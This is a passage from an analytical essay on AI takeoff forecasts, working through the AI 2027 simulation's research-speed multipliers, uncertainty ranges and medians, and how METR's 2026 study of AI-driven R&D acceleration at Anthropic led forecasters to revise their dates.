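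Nothing determines what the weights should be. When M is finite everywhere, the natural weight for a field is the human-only research time it takes, as in the calendar-time integral. That time is infinite for any field where people would never succeed, so those fields get all the weight and the average is infinite again. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this conceptually. They also put little effort into estimating where M levels off, because their story would go much the same if M stopped at 1,000.

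## Uncertainty in the forecast dates and the record so far

The range for the last gap before artificial superintelligence (ASI) is 2.4 to a million human-only years, so the forecast dates vary widely. Each run of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation draws an H for every gap and adds the resulting calendar times to a starting date of March 2027. The median is the middle date across all the runs, and the 80 per cent range excludes the earliest and latest tenth of runs.

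The ranges widen quickly with each milestone. The range for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is March 2027 to March 2028. For the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), it is May 2027 to 2034, and for ASI, June 2027 to some time after 2100.

### Why the medians don't add up

Suppose two gaps each take one, three or twelve months, with equal probability. The median for each is three months, which suggests six months for both. But there are nine equally likely pairs, with totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 13, 13, 15, 15 and 24 months, and the middle total is 13. One long delay in either gap makes the whole period long, and five of the nine pairs include one. (Averages do add up: 5.3 months for each gap and 10.7 for both.)

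This example assumes that the gaps are independent. If the second gap always equaled the first, the only possible totals would be 2, 6 and 24 months, and the median would again be six. The chance of the longest total would rise from one in nine to one in three. The takeoff forecast falls between these two cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a correlation of 0.8 between the research times behind the first two gaps, and they calculate the third gap partly from the second.

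A scenario has a similar problem if its authors build it by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next, because it then omits the long delay that will probably occur somewhere. At publication, AI 2027 was faster than its authors' median forecasts, although it was close to what most of them considered the most likely dates. Comparing events with the scenario therefore doesn't quite test those forecasts.

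### If the multipliers are wrong

The simulation holds the multipliers fixed, so the published ranges leave out an important source of error. The conversion formula shows how changing the multipliers affects the first gap, from superhuman coder to SAR, with H at its median of four years.

| Multipliers at start and end | Calendar time (years) |
|---|---|
| 5 and 25, as in the forecast | 0.40 |
| 2.5 and 25 | 0.63 |
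| 5 and 12.5 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 and 12.5 | 0.80 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 90 per cent ranges for these multipliers but didn't use them in the simulation. The range for the superhuman coder, 3.4 to 10, would put the first gap between 0.26 and 0.51 years. One of their methods for the SAR gave a range of 8 to 139, which would put the same gap between 0.23 and 0.64 years. If these errors were independent of each other and of H, the top of the gap's 80 per cent range would be about eight times the bottom, compared with 6.7 times when only H varies, so uncertainty about H would still matter most.

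An error that affects all the multipliers would be more serious. If every M were half as large, every gap would take twice as long, and the median time from superhuman coder to ASI would rise from 13 months to 26. Such an error is plausible because the forecasters got the 250 by multiplying the SAR's 25 by ten, and the 2,000 by multiplying the 250 by eight, so if the 25 is too high, the other two are as well.

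### Where the million years come from

The diminishing-returns formula for the last gap can be written as

$$H = Q\,(q^{\,j} - 1)$$

where Q is the research stock when the gap begins, q is the factor by which the stock grew over the previous gap, and j is the size of this gap relative to the previous one. With the median values (33.75, 2.25 and 1.5), H is 80 years. If j is 7.5, the top of its 80 per cent range, H is about 15,000 years. If j stays at 1.5 but the much earlier step from a median researcher to a SAR takes people 25 years instead of five, H is about 18,000 years. If both happen, it is over 60 billion.

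The long tail therefore comes from raising one uncertain number to the power of another, so it is weak evidence that superintelligence might be that difficult. For the second gap, this kind of formula gives a range of 2.3 to 380 human-only years. Three forecasters at FutureSearch gave a much narrower range of 1.75 to 27.

The tail also depends on keeping compute fixed. At the forecast's multipliers, a million human-only years would take almost 1,700 calendar years. Those years would multiply the median starting research stock about 30,000-fold, which is 15 doublings. If each doubling of the stock is worth one doubling of effective compute, and training compute grows 2.6-fold a year, larger training runs could supply the same improvement in about 11 years without any software progress. If each is worth two doublings of effective compute, they would take about 22 years. Compute growth will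 probably slow before then, but including it still turns most of the very long takeoffs into ones that last a decade or a few decades.

### The newer takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Model includes growing compute, and its distribution has fewer very slow takeoffs than AI 2027's. It also has fewer very fast ones. With Lifland's parameters, the median takeoff is slower than in AI 2027, but the probability of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median is still 38 per cent.

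In this model, a fast takeoff is more likely if the superhuman coder arrives early. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent accelerate at least as steeply as AI 2027, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. This is because the same parameters raise the effect of automation before and after that milestone, and because the forecasters assume that coding skill and research taste tend to improve together. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an earlier arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely. If full automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, and he thinks this could make the takeoff extremely fast.

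The forecasters don't treat the simulation's output as their final forecast. In December 2025, Lifland made these changes to his own results:

| Forecast | Simulation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated coder to ASI in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated coder to ASI in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

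He moved his forecast for the automated coder later because the model might contain mistakes and because a shortage of good training data could slow progress. He forecast a faster takeoff because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips, and because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2029 to 2030, although his intuition favoured earlier dates.

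These adjustments and the parameters both rely on judgement. In its spring 2026 update, the AI Futures Project attributes most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement about takeoff to one parameter, how quickly AI's research taste improves. Their disagreement about when the automated coder will arrive comes partly from intuition rather than from any parameter. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents points to 2027 or 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer.

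The dates before takeoff can be even more sensitive to a single choice. Kwa found that changing one time-horizon parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching from a trend in which each doubling gets easier to a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the date was 2030.

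The dates are less spread out in Kwa's model for METR. Slow automation alone delays 99 per cent automation beyond 2036 only if raising the automated share of research tasks from 50 to 73 per cent requires more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, since he tried only variations on one family of models, and a forecaster has to assign a probability to progress stalling.

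New evidence should usually narrow these ranges, but slow progress could widen them. The AI Futures Project explains that if the milestones seem further away, the remaining probability gets spread over later years, when compute and staff will be growing more slowly.

### The first grades

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after its publication. If progress continued at 65 per cent of that pace, the coder would take about 35 months and arrive in about March 2028.

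The 65 per cent is weak evidence about M, however, because it mostly reflects benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The forecasters estimated that progress on the speed-up from AI itself was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The miss was proportionally large, but the scenario has M at only 1.5 in early 2026, so the shortfall was at most about 0.5. An M this close to 1 is also hard to measure.

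Revenue was 80 per cent of the predicted level when the forecasters published the grades, and later rose above it. Revenue shows how useful customers find AI, but it can grow quickly without AI making research faster.

### The 2026 evidence from Anthropic

Much better evidence about M came in November 2026, when METR published a study of AI R&D at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and compute, results for unreleased models, and staff interviews. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

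Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

These figures describe progress as a whole, so they have to be converted into M. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. If software supplied half of ordinary progress,

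$$1.8 = \tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 2.6$$

The same calculation gives an M of about 1.5 for METR's lower figure and 4.2 for its higher one. In AI 2027, M is 2 to 3 in January 2027, so the central estimate puts Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario. The AI Futures Project's own comparison puts Anthropic five months ahead.

Diminishing returns mean that M could be higher than 2.6. If human research effort grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, keeping software growth at 2.6 times its old rate for a whole year would require M to rise from 2.6 to 5.8. METR thinks that AI contributed less in late 2025 than a year later, so the speed-up from AI was probably not constant over the year. If METR's central estimates are right, an M between 2.6 and 5.8 seems reasonable.

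An M of 2.6 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's simpler model. AI would have to do about 99 per cent of research tasks with his middle value for the labour exponent, and 93 per cent even with the highest value. But METR's interviewees said that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still a smaller part of the work. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI help adds more to progress than it does in Kwa's model.

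Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55, which Kwa used in his later estimate for Anthropic, fits better. It gives an M of 2.6 if AI makes each researcher 5.7 times as productive. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

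### How much confidence the estimate deserves

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can check the trend in benchmark scores but not much of the reasoning about its causes. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

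According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate improvement in more open-ended work because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive.

The 80 per cent attributed to AI matters because Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company can attribute to AI. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 and did not find that it had met the threshold. On METR's central figures, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.8, slightly below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.8 and 2 to settle the matter, and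 McCandlish has promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, published between the Opus card and METR's study, gave a speed-up of 1.7. The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 each compare recent progress with an earlier trend, and METR's is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three figures should therefore not be read as monthly measurements of a rising M.

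Mowshowitz says the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, although he was always sceptical of that reading. He thinks it no longer works once the internal models are included. This is some evidence that growth has sped up, but it depends on a few recent data points.

Even a correct average for the year would leave the growth of M uncertain. If M averaged 2.6, it could have stayed at 2.6 all year or risen linearly from 1.2 to 4. Ignoring diminishing returns, both paths produce 2.6 human-only years of research in that year. If the same trends continued, the next year would produce another 2.6 on the first path and 5.4 on the second.

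### The forecasters' response

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier, after a larger change in April. The revision after METR's study was much larger than either. On 10 November, the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

Mowshowitz summarises the change in forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and all the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's study was the largest reason for the change. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one they now saw only about a 4 per cent chance.

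A higher current M can't easily explain a three-year shift on its own. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, but METR's central figures imply 1.8. The extra speed (M − 1) is then 0.8 instead of 0.15 to 0.3, which is 1.4 to 2.4 doublings higher. If the extra speed doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, someone who had held Greenblatt's view would move their dates 7 to 12 months earlier. A larger revision also needs faster growth in M, stronger feedback or some other evidence.

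Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks some people ignored earlier evidence from the companies and are now overreacting to the exact points on one graph. His caution seems right, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates a great deal. Lifland's December 2025 adjustment lengthened his timelines, as had his adjustment to the earlier AI 2027 model. He had been glad of the earlier adjustment, but if the new forecast is right, the December one moved him further from the truth.

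### Testing the feedback

The strength of the feedback is the hardest quantity to test. METR looked for shortages of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. This makes an early stall less likely, but it doesn't show that the feedback outweighs diminishing returns. METR said it was not confident in its assessment, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

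Testing directly whether successive doublings of M get shorter or longer requires at least two doublings. Suppose M doubled from 1.3 to 2.6 in the ten months to October 2026. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in AI 2027, M reaches 5.2 in May 2027. If each takes 1.2 times as long, as in the AI Futures Model's median case with only taste improving, M reaches 5.2 in October 2027. That five-month difference would be hard to detect when the present estimate of M could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.2.

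Measuring software progress separately would help. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If companies also disclosed how much compute each training run used, forecasters could estimate how much of the improvement came from software and compare that with the growth in research effort. They would still need other measures for the later stages of training, when models learn to use their knowledge on long tasks.
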